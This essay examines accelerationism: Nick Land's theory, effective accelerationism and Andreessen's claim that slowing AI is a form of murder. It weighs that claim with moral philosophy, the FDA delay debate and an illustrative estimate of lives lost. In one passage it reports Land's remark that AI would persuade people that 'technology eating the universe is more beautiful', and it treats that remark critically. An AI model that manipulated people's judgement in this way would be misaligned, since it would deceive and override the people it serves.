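Land's 2017 essay adds that thinking takes time, so if events speed up while parliaments and committees don't, there is less time to decide anything. By the time people agree that something must be done, doing it would take too long. Land imagines the accelerationist replying to them, "You're finally saying that now?"

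Land's argument that deliberation always comes too late describes a real difficulty, since a law can take years and new AI models arrive every few months. But frightened governments can move fast. In 2022 the authorities locked down Shanghai, the major commercial city where Land lived, within days. The argument is also suspiciously convenient, because it makes any objection to accelerationism just another example of people failing to keep up. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an openly rude polemic, attacks this as a position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

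### Other movements with the same name

The bloggers who took up accelerationism around 2008 were mostly on the left. Matt Colquhoun, who writes Xenogothic, explains that they found Land's description of capitalism accurate but wanted to prove his conclusions wrong. Mark Fisher proposed accelerating only what capitalism sets in motion and then has to obstruct, such as desires it creates but cannot satisfy. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left accelerationism that would separate technological progress from capitalism.

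Land dismissed the attempt, arguing that anything which consistently feeds acceleration is capital "necessarily, or by essence". This settles the dispute by definition. If a publicly owned laboratory made the fastest progress in AI, he would have to call it capital too, and his prediction that capital always wins would hold no matter who owned the machines.

In the early 2010s Land became a leading writer of neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy. Its other main author, Curtis Yarvin, proposed running states as companies. Land adopted Yarvin's term "the Cathedral" for the universities, media and bureaucracies that he accused of holding technology back. Compact treats Land's turn to neoreaction as a smaller change than it looks, because he already wanted to free capitalism from what he called the "human security system" in the 1990s and had changed only his view of who was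 holding it back.

Effective accelerationists share Land's dislike of restraints on acceleration, but the Notes contain no call to abolish elections. The closest passage is a footnote about an archipelago of competing communities. This resembles Yarvin's plan, but Beff and bayeslord connect it with the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's idea of "network states".

Violent far-right "accelerationism" is different from effective accelerationism. In March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and used the word in his manifesto for a strategy of provoking social collapse. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* dates this usage to the late 2010s and notes that some people still see common influences behind the far-right and far-left versions. Lê's *The No-Human Future* (2026), an essay in Aeon, argues that the terrorists and the technology investors have both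 misunderstood Land, because he has no interest in saving any human population, let alone a racially pure one. That doesn't clear Land of racism, since d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* reports that he endorses what he calls "race realism" and rejects the postwar ethical order on that basis.

### Where Land, the Notes and the manifesto part ways

The movement differs most sharply from Land over whether humans survive, which Land thinks they don't. According to a passage of Lê's essay quoted in Science and Culture, all that people can contribute to this future is to "get out of the way". Andreessen keeps the idea of a techno-capital machine but rejects this outcome. He writes that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that "it serves us."

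The usual argument that markets serve people is that firms profit by giving customers what they want. This holds while people have wages to spend and skills that somebody needs. If machines did most of the work and made most of the investment decisions, firms might grow by serving one another, and the argument would weaken at the point where Land's prediction begins. Andreessen could answer that people would own the machines and live on the returns. That may happen, but it depends on ownership laws and on the machines continuing to follow them.

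Beff and bayeslord fall between these two positions. They have no allegiance to biology, but they hope that minds will last, whatever those minds are made of. Studio Dirt finds a similar hope in an early e/acc text's call to build systems of stewardship that would preserve human consciousness and whatever consciousness might follow it.

This hope depends on an assumption about consciousness. Beff and bayeslord think consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. They say nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning clever systems that experience nothing, because it would lose out in evolution to conscious kinds. They don't explain why. Nobody knows whether consciousness helps a system win resources. If it doesn't, the competition they recommend could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, and everything they value would be gone. Land doesn't need the assumption,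 since he never promised that the process would preserve anything.

Land and the effective accelerationists also differ over whether anyone can steer the process. Land told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* (2025), that "you can't command the process, but you can move with it." He called this "alignment" and said it was the only agency left to people. AI researchers use the word for the opposite, making machines follow human intentions. In the conversation with Lê, he agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism are at least strongly analogous, because each tries to subject a runaway intelligence to human purposes. Effective accelerationists often treat AI safety as a political programme for controlling the economy, and Land's theory implies that it is one.

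In Land's essay, people carry the process for a while but don't propel it. Like Land, Beff and bayeslord reject control from above, but they still ask readers to help the process along. Andreessen departs furthest from Land, calling for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

Andreessen, Beff and bayeslord all think the process is good, but for different reasons. Andreessen values it because it solves human problems, and he knows of none that more technology cannot solve. Beff and bayeslord value it because civilisation grows. Land calls it "inherently nihilistic", with no meaning beyond its own expansion, and he told Sobchak that "the acceleration isn't progress." Yet he plainly admires it. Lê traces this admiration to a wish to puncture human vanity. The young Land expected a revolution against capitalism to do this, but from about 1993 he looked to capitalism's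 machines instead, because he thought a superintelligence would show people that they had never been the centre of anything.

That leaves human approval with no authority over the outcome, as an exchange from early 2026 shows. Land was speaking at a party in San Francisco among young employees of AI companies. Grimes, who had played under the "Accelerate or die" banner in 2023, told him she felt an urge to make it all stop and see more beauty. According to Kritik Bakis, Land replied that AI would "persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful". This should alarm an adherent who thinks acceleration is good for people, because it implies that people's later satisfaction would not prove that acceleration had been good for them.

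### Can something inevitable be slowed?

Accelerationists often argue against a slowdown by saying both that nobody can stop techno-capital and that slowing it does terrible harm, which in the manifesto amounts to murder. These arguments are hard to combine. If nobody can stop or delay the process, then trying to slow it is futile and costs no lives, so it is hardly a crime. If people can delay it, the harm may be real, but inevitability is no longer a reason to give up trying.

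Adherents tend to argue from inevitability when another of their arguments is in trouble. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* describes telling adherents that a tendency of the universe need not be good. Instead of answering, they said that fighting the universe was pointless because you would lose. This is one opponent's recollection, but the movement's own texts contain the same tension. Andreessen wants deliberate effort "to ensure the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever", which would be unnecessary if the spiral were inevitable.

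The best reply to Land came from Lê, who suggested to him that capitalism is a track we can't get off, but that politics can still make the train go faster or slower. Land told him he had it exactly right.

The two claims, that the outcome is inevitable and that delay is deadly, can both be true. If a process grows in proportion to its size at a steady rate r per year, it will be a thousand times larger after about 6.9/r years. That takes 69 years at 10% a year and 138 years at 5%. Any positive rate eventually reaches the same size, but people who would have benefited from an earlier arrival may die during the extra 69 years.

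Accelerationists can call AI inevitable and still condemn slowing it without contradiction, because people may die during the delay whom AI would have saved. But this argument doesn't depend on inevitability. Someone who believed that AI might never arrive could count the same deaths, and would have even more reason to hurry. The argument also assumes that these deaths matter, and nothing in Land's view implies that they do. An accelerationist who objects to them has returned to ordinary human values.

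The case against delay also depends on which outcome is inevitable. Even if machines more capable than people will arrive whatever anyone does, it doesn't follow that every version of their arrival is equally likely. A slower approach might leave time to learn how to control them. And if the inevitable outcome is the one Land predicts, with no humans left, then delay gives people more years of life. Only someone who expects the outcome to be good for people can say that delay robs them.

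In the conversation with Lê, Land says rivalry is what makes the process so hard to stop. He argues that capitalism began in northern Italy because the city states could not agree, so an engineer could take an invention from one to the next and sell each an advantage over its neighbours. He describes capitalism as basically "the exploitation of the coordination problem". This account supports the warning against slowing down alone, but it also implies that an agreement among all the rivals could work.

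Land's own examples suggest that capitalism can be contained. He says that the Chinese were for a long time "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening", and he worries that a China without competitors would contain it again. He also admits that he and other neoreactionaries had feared that politics was destroying capitalism in the West. A society may therefore be able to push the rate to zero or below, in which case the process never reaches the threshold.

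Land does not think he has resolved this. He compares it to the old difficulty in Calvinist theology, where God has ordained everything and people are still responsible for what they do. From the human side, the plan might fail. From the other side, failure makes no sense, and he thinks the other side is the stronger. This may satisfy a believer, but it is useless as a prediction, because a temporary slowdown and a successful containment would both be compatible with the plan until the very end. To call slowing AI a crime, an adherent needs the human side, where choices change what happens.

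### What Land and his readers make of e/acc

Land does not judge effective accelerationism by name in his interviews with Compact, Sobchak and Lê. He told Compact that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the technology industry and wasn't in regular contact with anyone there. He does welcome some American communists who favour acceleration because they expect it to abolish human labour and bring about communism. He thinks they are wrong about the outcome, but he told Lê that if they recommend acceleration, "then I'm your brother." By that standard he would also welcome effective accelerationists and regard their hopes for humanity as a harmless mistake. When he met technology workers in San Francisco, he said that everyone seemed to be doing "amazing things".

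Land's readers are less generous to e/acc. In *The No-Human Future*, Lê describes it as a radical faith in technical solutions, far from the strange philosophy it borrows from. On Xenogothic, Colquhoun more bluntly calls it "rubbish", a rebranding of free-market optimism for the age of AI. Colquhoun objects most that the movement has removed the wish for revolution and makes no attempt to distinguish its idea of progress from whatever capitalism produces. On an Acid Horizon podcast, Colquhoun and the hosts argue that the manifesto shows no understanding of its influences, including Land.

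Benjamin Noys, who coined "accelerationism" as a term of criticism, sees more continuity. His *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) treats e/acc as evidence that the right-wing strain has lasted while the left-wing one has faded. He observes that effective accelerationists welcome the prospect of corporations turning into living beings, which is a nightmare in William Gibson's cyberpunk novels. He objects that they turn technology into a mythical force, so that the practical question of who controls it disappears and people are left with the "pseudo-solution" of merging with it.

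These critics are partly describing different texts. Noys summarises e/acc as a plan to spread human consciousness, "or whatever replaces that consciousness", through the universe, which fits the Notes. Colquhoun was responding to the manifesto and to Garry Tan's tweet about human abundance, and Lê also quotes the manifesto. The Notes continue part of Land's project, but in the manifesto Andreessen uses Land's vocabulary to make an argument much closer to the ordinary case for free markets.

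### The charge of devaluing human beings

In October 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson's audience of millions that Land thinks "we are building the demons from the Book of Revelation with AI". When Carlson asked whether this was really Land's position, Flynn said it was the position of a lot of these people. After Lê's essay came out the following June, Science and Culture, a site of the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design, described a "war on human exceptionalism" with dark motives behind the talk of utopia. Secular critics make the charge too, including the contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who called Beff's version of e/acc "completely anti-human".

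This is a fair description of Land, and he would probably not mind it, but attributing his views to everyone who uses his vocabulary is much less fair. One LessWrong commenter, under *What is up with e/acc*, says that most adherents just like new technology and expect it to make lives longer and better. They see people who want to slow AI much as they would see people who wanted to ban penicillin, and they think a rogue AI is so unlikely that they expect AI to save far more lives than it takes. These adherents value human life as most people do, and they disagree with advocates of a pause about how likely a rogue AI is.

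Beff's position is harder to judge. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, calls it a smear to say that he would accept an AI that killed everyone. According to the commenter, Beff has said he doesn't expect this to happen because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. But that reasoning gives humans little protection. If only the total amount of consciousness matters, replacing eight billion people with a trillion conscious machines would be an improvement. Beff would also need to argue that killing people is wrong even when better or more numerous minds could replace them. Most people already believe this, because they think each person has a claim not to die that creating a successor can't satisfy.

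The murder claim depends on the same belief, because calling someone's death a form of murder implies that this particular person mattered and that later gains elsewhere do not cancel the loss. Andreessen objects to a slowdown because patients will die waiting for a cure, while a post-humanist could object mainly because it postpones the growth of intelligence.

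## What does it mean to call slowing AI a form of murder?

Marc Andreessen published the manifesto on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. It is about 5,000 words long, and many of its paragraphs are single sentences that begin with "We believe". The accusation of murder is one sentence in a short section on intelligence, and he gives no argument for it there. Readers have to reconstruct the argument from the surrounding sentences and from what Andreessen said later, when an interviewer asked him to defend it.

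### The case for growth

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) starts from the belief that everything good depends on economic growth. An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. He thinks populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going forever. He wants markets to direct that growth, and he cites Hayek against central planning.

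He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, and the public gets the rest. If that is right, most of the loss from a delay would fall on the public, so Andreessen can object to restrictions on his own industry on the public's behalf. But the estimate is an average over past technologies, so it can't show that a particular new one will do more good than harm.

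Early in the text, Andreessen quotes the economist Paul Collier's remark that growth is not a cure-all but "lack of growth is a kill-all". Collier was writing about the world's poorest countries, where decades of stagnation kill people through hunger and untreated disease. Showing that slower AI research in California would also kill people requires a further argument.

### The accusation and its premises

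Andreessen calls AI "a universal problem solver" and says it can save lives "if we let it". He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI can fix. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are a form of murder.

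Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) took "any deceleration" to include any pause in AI development, and 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* put regulation in its headline. Andreessen's manifesto mentions regulation only in the phrase "regulatory capture", but a rule that slows development is still a deceleration, and so is a company's own decision to hold a model back for more testing. Axios also reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen, who would appear at Schumer's forum on AI the following week.

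Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. AI will prevent deaths.
2. A slowdown keeps some of that AI from existing, at least for a time.
3. Someone who prevents a rescue kills the people it would have saved.
4. Therefore, someone who slows AI commits a form of murder.

Many people who want to slow AI would accept that it will prevent deaths and that a delay would postpone some of the benefit. But they would deny that preventing a rescue is the same as killing. Even if they conceded that point, slowing AI would not necessarily be murder, because killing by accident or in self-defence is not murder.

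### Is preventing a rescue the same as killing?

The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. She wrote that there is surely something wrong with letting strangers abroad die of hunger, as most people in rich countries do, but that it is not the same as sending them poisoned food. If slowing AI amounts to withholding help, it is like failing to send food.

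Accelerationists can fairly answer that a government that stops a laboratory does more than withhold help. Suppose a man is drowning and a passer-by throws him a lifebelt, but someone else catches it and walks away. Most people would blame the person who took it for the death almost as if he had pushed the man into the water. In 1999 the philosopher Matthew Hanser argued that preventing people from being saved is a separate category from both killing and letting die.

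In 1993, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan offered a case that helps to distinguish killing from letting die. A man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people who have jumped, he lets the man die. The net moves the same way in both cases, but the firefighter is redirecting help that he himself was providing.

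On this account, it matters who slows AI. A laboratory that delays its own model resembles the firefighter, while a government that halts someone else's project looks more like the enemy. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" covers both. McMahan also thought it mattered whether the help was already working without further effort. That weakens the comparison with the net in both cases, because an AI system that nobody has trained yet isn't saving anyone.

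### Intention and foresight

Judith Jarvis Thomson, another American philosopher, imagined two husbands who want their wives dead. Alfred puts cleaning fluid in his wife's coffee. Bert's wife puts it in her own coffee by mistake, and Bert has the antidote but doesn't give it to her. Bert seems about as bad as Alfred, although he only lets his wife die. Thomson warned against concluding from one such pair that letting die is always as bad as killing. But the example shows why "murder" can seem the right word even for someone who withholds a cure, if he does it because he wants the person to die.

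People who ask for a pause don't want patients to die, and the deaths wouldn't help them get what they want. If the patients recovered by some other means, a campaigner for a pause would be glad and Bert would be disappointed. Moral philosophers have long used this sort of test to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee.

Foreseeing a death without aiming at it is not a complete excuse. In English law, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if he knew that his act was virtually certain to cause it. The standard example is a man who blows up an aircraft in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo. A drug company that bought a rival's cure and shelved it to protect its own sales would come close to this. If anyone slowed AI from a similar motive, Andreessen's language would be easier to defend.

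But most advocates of a pause think they are preventing deaths. Suppose a bystander snatches away a rope thrown to a drowning man because he believes it is a live cable. If he is wrong, he has made a terrible mistake, perhaps an inexcusable one if he had no good reason for his belief, but hardly anyone would call it murder. People would need to know how good his evidence was to judge him, and the same is true of those who want to slow AI.

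### Nameless victims and an unbuilt rescuer

Nobody can say which patients a slowdown would harm. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save a six-year-old girl whose story they have heard, but will hardly notice that a cut in hospital funding causes a few more deaths across a state, though those victims are just as real. A terrorist who leaves a bomb in a railway station commits murder without knowing who will die, so Andreessen is right that deaths matter no less when the victims can't be named.

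The bomber's victims get nothing in return for the danger, but a slowdown that delays a cure someone might need could also save that person from a disaster. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, a person could reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of dying from a disease in exchange for a lower risk of dying in a disaster. Societies make similar trades when they set speed limits. A higher limit can be expected to kill some people, but few would call the legislators who voted for it murderers.

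A separate difficulty is that the AI that would save these patients doesn't exist yet. That alone doesn't excuse anyone, since an arsonist who burns down a laboratory the night before it finishes a vaccine has done something much like stealing a lifebelt from a drowning man. But the arsonist knows roughly what he is destroying. For an AI model to save a patient, somebody has to train it, researchers have to find a treatment with its help, the treatment has to succeed in trials, and doctors have to get it to the patient in time. A slowdown might delay the treatment by the full length of the pause, or by much less if the trials were the bottleneck. The longer and less certain this chain is, the less a slowdown resembles stealing the lifebelt and the more it resembles cutting a research budget.

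### Andreessen's own defence

Andreessen defended the line in a late 2023 interview with the policy writer James Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. Pethokoukis called the line an obvious truth, said it had bothered some people and asked Andreessen to explain it.

Andreessen began with nuclear power. He said President Nixon had wanted a thousand new reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then approved no new plant for 40 years. (The gap was somewhat shorter, since in 2012 the commission licensed two reactors in Georgia, the first new construction it had approved since 1978.) Meanwhile, millions of people a year die from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned at home. He said that medicine was missing advances in a very similar way "because we are trying to hold back AI". He cited the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who taught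 that people should count a policy's unseen effects as well as its visible ones. By that principle, Andreessen said, the preventable deaths are "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

Bastiat's principle supports the claim that the deaths count, but it doesn't show who is to blame. Someone killed by lightning loses as much as someone shot dead, but has not been murdered. The comparison with a gun depends on treating people who want a slowdown as the shooters, which is the point in dispute.

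His example also shows how easy it is to overstate the link between a policy and a death. More reactors in the United States would have cut air pollution there, but they would not have replaced cooking fires in Indian or Nigerian villages, where people also needed power lines, stoves and the money to pay for them. The link was no clearer for AI. In late 2023 no American law limited the training of AI models, and the laboratories had not adopted the six-month pause requested that March, so no pause was holding back AI in medicine.

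Andreessen's firm has not disowned the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, an October 2023 conversation about the text. This suggests that the firm is still proud of the manifesto as a whole, but it is weak evidence of the firm's view of any one sentence.

### The invisible graveyard

Economists made a similar argument about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) half a century before the manifesto. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, where FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it. Manufacturers already had to show that a new drug was safe, and Congress responded in 1962 by also requiring them to prove that it worked.

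In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, as Mulligan (2021) recounts in *Peltzman Revisited*. Congress had meant to keep useless drugs off the market, so the drop alone doesn't show that the law did harm. But Peltzman found that drugs the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

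Others tried to count the people who died because drugs were delayed. According to FEE, a free-market foundation, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in 1979 that a single heart drug, alprenolol, could have saved more than 10,000 Americans a year. Swedish doctors had already been prescribing it for three years. In 1985, the policy consultant Dale Gieringer estimated that delays across the whole system caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, according to a passage from his article reproduced in *Quotations*, a page on a website critical of the FDA. He thought the FDA prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade by being more cautious than regulators abroad, and he warned that the data were uncertain.

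Econlib (2017) gives a more recent case. Some countries had misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin can cause, as early as 1985, but the FDA approved it only in December 1988. Sam Kazman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), which campaigns against regulation, used the agency's estimates to calculate that the drug would have saved 8,000 to 15,000 lives a year. Over about three years, that comes to more than 20,000 and perhaps as many as 50,000 "innocent lives", though the total depends on how many patients would have taken the drug.

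Ceonzo explains in *The FDA’s Invisible Graveyard During the Pandemic* that the economist Alex Tabarrok describes such people as lying in an "invisible graveyard". CEI's *Deadly Overcaution* similarly asks how many people died yesterday waiting for a drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. Wardell's and Kazman's figures describe drugs that came late, and *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) adds the drugs that are never developed because testing costs too much.

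Regulators have a reason to overlook these deaths. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of a hypothetical boy called Tommy. If an approved drug kills him, television crews film his parents and Congress holds hearings. If he dies for want of a drug still under review, his parents may never learn that it existed. Reviewers therefore fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one. CEI's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* adds that Kelsey's honours taught her colleagues the same lesson, since no one received a medal for approving drugs quickly.

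Critics of the FDA thus have a strong case that a cautious agency can kill people without anyone noticing. The best evidence comes from work that counts deaths from both delay and unsafe drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years, so the gain was at least three times the loss. The same method would have favoured delay if the loss had been larger than the gain.

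The precedent fits AI imperfectly. Wardell could estimate what Americans were missing because Swedes were already taking the drug, but no country already has the AI of 2040, so its effect on death rates can't be estimated the same way. FDA critics also argue that mistakes in approving drugs tend to be corrected, since patients fall ill, doctors complain and companies withdraw the product. That is true of many AI products too, but it would not be true of a system whose first serious error could not be undone.

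The critics' conclusions differ as well. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* attributes reviewers' delays of good drugs to bad incentives and proposes changing those incentives. This diagnosis is more useful than murder because it identifies what legislators should change.

### The attack on precaution

Andreessen also calls the Precautionary Principle "deeply immoral". He told Pethokoukis that it forbids any new technology until somebody proves it harmless, and that opponents can always claim some harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more careful version of this objection, arguing that a strict precautionary principle forbids every course of action because doing nothing also carries risks.

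But the objection also applies to the murder claim. Andreessen says that nobody may slow a technology that might save lives, just as a strict believer in precaution says that nobody may release one that might kill. Both let one kind of possible death settle the matter, regardless of how many people might die the other way.

The economist John Quiggin (2023), replying to the manifesto nine days after it appeared, pointed out that people can apply the principle to some things and not others. Most people want it for new medicines, and few want it for new restaurant menus. Even many of the FDA's critics, who want faster approval, would keep some testing. So it would be useful to ask which AI systems are more like medicines and which are more like menus, but Andreessen never does.

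His history is also doubtful. He writes that the principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", but scholars usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution and other environmental harms in the early 1970s. Techdirt's *Moving Fast And Breaking Things Is The Opposite Of Tech Optimism* (2023) replied that he has the story backwards, and that the excessive caution about nuclear power had other causes. If accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl frightened voters away from reactors, accelerationists should worry that a serious AI accident could slow AI more than early safety rules would.

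### A murder without murderers

Andreessen is oddly friendly toward the people he has just accused of a form of murder. He says his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas, and that his readers should help the people "captured" by those ideas escape. He ends his list of enemies with an invitation to join him, adding that "the water is warm".

He was even kinder to some of them in the interview. He compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, which both Baptists and bootleggers supported. The "Baptists" of AI sincerely fear it, he said, while the "bootleggers" run big companies and want rules that will shut out smaller rivals. By his own account, some of the people he accuses believe they are protecting human life, and that belief is usually enough to rule out murder. The accusation would fit the bootleggers better, but he doesn't limit it to them.

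One way to understand the charge is that a system can kill people even though nobody in it means to. Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, made such an accusation in 1845. He wrote that English society knowingly kept factory workers in conditions that sent them to an early grave, and that this was murder even though "no man sees the murderer". Andreessen, who blames many of his enemies' ideas on communism, would probably not welcome the comparison. But if a death counts as murder because society could have prevented it, markets can be accused of murder too, since they leave some people unable to afford a cure that already exists.

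Andreessen is more moderate elsewhere in the manifesto, where he says that change "only happens on the margin" and prefers practical improvements to utopias. People who think on the margin ask whether the problems one more month of testing would catch justify the delay. That kind of weighing doesn't apply to murder, which is wrong in any amount. If Andreessen applied his own method to AI, he would have to judge each delay separately instead of condemning "any deceleration".

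Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* similarly complained that Andreessen attacks terms such as "risk management", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", even though his firm has a written code of ethics and he sits on the board of Meta, which employs many people to work on trust and safety. It said the passage on saving lives would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped there. It quoted that passage up to the sentence on friendly fire and left out the accusation of murder that follows.

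### How far the principle reaches

If preventing a life-saving technology is murder, then many people who have never thought about AI safety are guilty of it. A tax on company profits leaves less money for research, a planning authority that refuses a licence for a data centre slows the training of models, and a laboratory that keeps its methods secret slows its competitors. Investors who put their money elsewhere would be guilty too. In 2022 Andreessen's firm raised $4.5 billion to invest in cryptocurrency and related businesses, money that could have funded work on AI and medicine. It would be absurd to call all of this murder, so the principle must be too broad.

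The obvious repair is to limit the charge to people who use force. Thomson wrote in 1971 that if only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's hand could cure her, it would be very nice of him to fly in from the West Coast, but she would have no right to it. Locking him in his hotel room to keep him from coming would be different, because it uses force. On this view, investors may decline to fund AI, but governments may not stop willing developers from building it.

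This version is more plausible, and it suits Andreessen's politics. But a company that slowed down voluntarily would have done nothing wrong, and neither would several companies that agreed to slow down together, so his claim about "any deceleration" would again be false. Governments would still be guilty of murder for imposing taxes and licences, including the taxes that pay for the strong American military he wants. To avoid that conclusion, he would have to allow that some good purposes justify the use of force even when it delays a cure. Advocates of a pause could then reply that preventing a disaster is such a purpose.

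The principle also applies to people who speed AI up. If a company releases a system that kills people, and longer testing would have prevented the deaths, those deaths were avoidable too. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, David Meyer (2023) asked about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end". Andreessen acknowledged to Pethokoukis that every new technology brings risks, and said that people should move forward and deal with the harms as they come. That may be a good policy, but it doesn't explain why only the deaths caused by slowing AI are murder.

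### What remains without the word

The manifesto's early critics mostly attacked its tone and its author. Fortune (2023) called Andreessen an expert provocateur and found the text more notable for its style than its substance. 404 Media thought he was fighting a straw man, and pointed out that venture capitalists gain if only markets decide how people use AI. Karpf (2023), in *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, wrote that many people had ridiculed the manifesto but it had become a password in Silicon Valley. These points help explain why the text exists and who liked it, but they don't address the argument that slowing AI lets patients die who might have lived.

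That patient is the reason to take seriously the weaker claim that a slowdown may cause avoidable deaths, and that anyone who proposes one should try to count them. The claim doesn't require a theory of blocked rescue, and it applies equally to laboratories, governments and voters. It also allows that a slowdown would be justified if it caused few deaths and prevented a likely catastrophe. A long slowdown that prevented nothing would be a disaster, even if no one had committed a crime.

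The murder claim also depends on which AI a slowdown would affect. Meyer asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. The open letter of March 2023 sought a pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have affected specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Andreessen's best reply is that he expects cures to come from general systems, his "universal problem solver", so pausing those would delay medicine as well. If he is right, even a narrow pause would lead to deaths that could have been prevented, and the number would depend on how soon such systems would produce treatments and how many people those treatments would save.

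## How many lives would a slowdown cost?

An estimate can begin with everyone who dies in a year and then narrow that number to the people whom faster AI would have saved. A simple version multiplies five quantities:

lives lost = D × s × f × h × t

D is the number of deaths in the world each year, and s is the share of them that AI-driven advances would eventually prevent. The share of those advances that need the systems a slowdown targets is f. The share that nothing else holds up is h, because faster AI would not bring an advance to patients any sooner if, for example, a shortage of trial volunteers were delaying it. The slowdown sets AI back by t years.

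Only D is known with any precision. Statistics Times (2025) gives United Nations projections of 62.4 million deaths in 2024 and 63.1 million in 2025. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) uses the same UN edition and expects its next update in July 2027. As an illustration, suppose that AI would prevent 1% of deaths, that half of the advances need the slowed systems, that nothing else holds up half of those, and that the slowdown sets AI back by one year:

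63 million × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 157,500

That is slightly fewer than the 173,000 people who die worldwide on an average day. Nobody has measured the three fractions, so the figure is an example, not an estimate.

Most of these deaths would come years after the slowdown. Suppose a treatment would save 100,000 people a year from 2036 onwards. If a slowdown in 2027 delays it until 2037, the 100,000 extra deaths come in 2036. Treatments usually spread gradually, but this does not change the total. If the number of lives saved each year rises to some level and stays there, delaying the whole rise by t years means t times that many more deaths. The formula also counts every death equally, although saving a child gives more years of life than saving a very old person.

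The next table changes one quantity at a time and leaves the others as they were in the example.

| Quantity | Low value | Lives lost | High value | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths AI would prevent (s) | 0.1% | 16,000 | 10% | 1.6 million |
| Share that needs the slowed systems (f) | 0.1 | 32,000 | 0.9 | 280,000 |
| Share not held up elsewhere (h) | 0.1 | 32,000 | 0.9 | 280,000 |
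| Years of delay (t) | 0.5 | 79,000 | 10 | 1.6 million |

Doubling any quantity doubles the result, so s and t affect it most only because they have the widest plausible ranges. The estimated number of lives lost to the slowdown runs from about 300, if every quantity takes its low value, to about 51 million, if every quantity takes its high value.

The delay could also be shorter or longer than the planned pause. Companies that could not train larger models could still buy chips and improve their methods, so they might later make up part of the lost time. But a pause could last much longer than planned. Andreessen's example of nuclear power, where American reactor building stalled for decades, helps explain why accelerationists might doubt that a one-year pause would end on time.

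### Evidence that AI saves lives

One per cent of all deaths is 630,000 people a year. AI could prevent about that many by halving road deaths, which the World Health Organization puts at about 1.2 million a year. The best data on driverless cars come from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By June 2026 its robotaxis had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction.

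The company has an obvious interest in this result, but its method is reasonably careful. It takes its human benchmark from police records and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It doesn't correct the serious-crash figure for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, made a similar comparison over 56.7 million miles.

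The number of deaths the cars prevent is less clear. On American roads, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles would normally involve about three deaths, too few for a firm comparison. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Most of the world's road deaths happen in poorer countries where Waymo does not operate.

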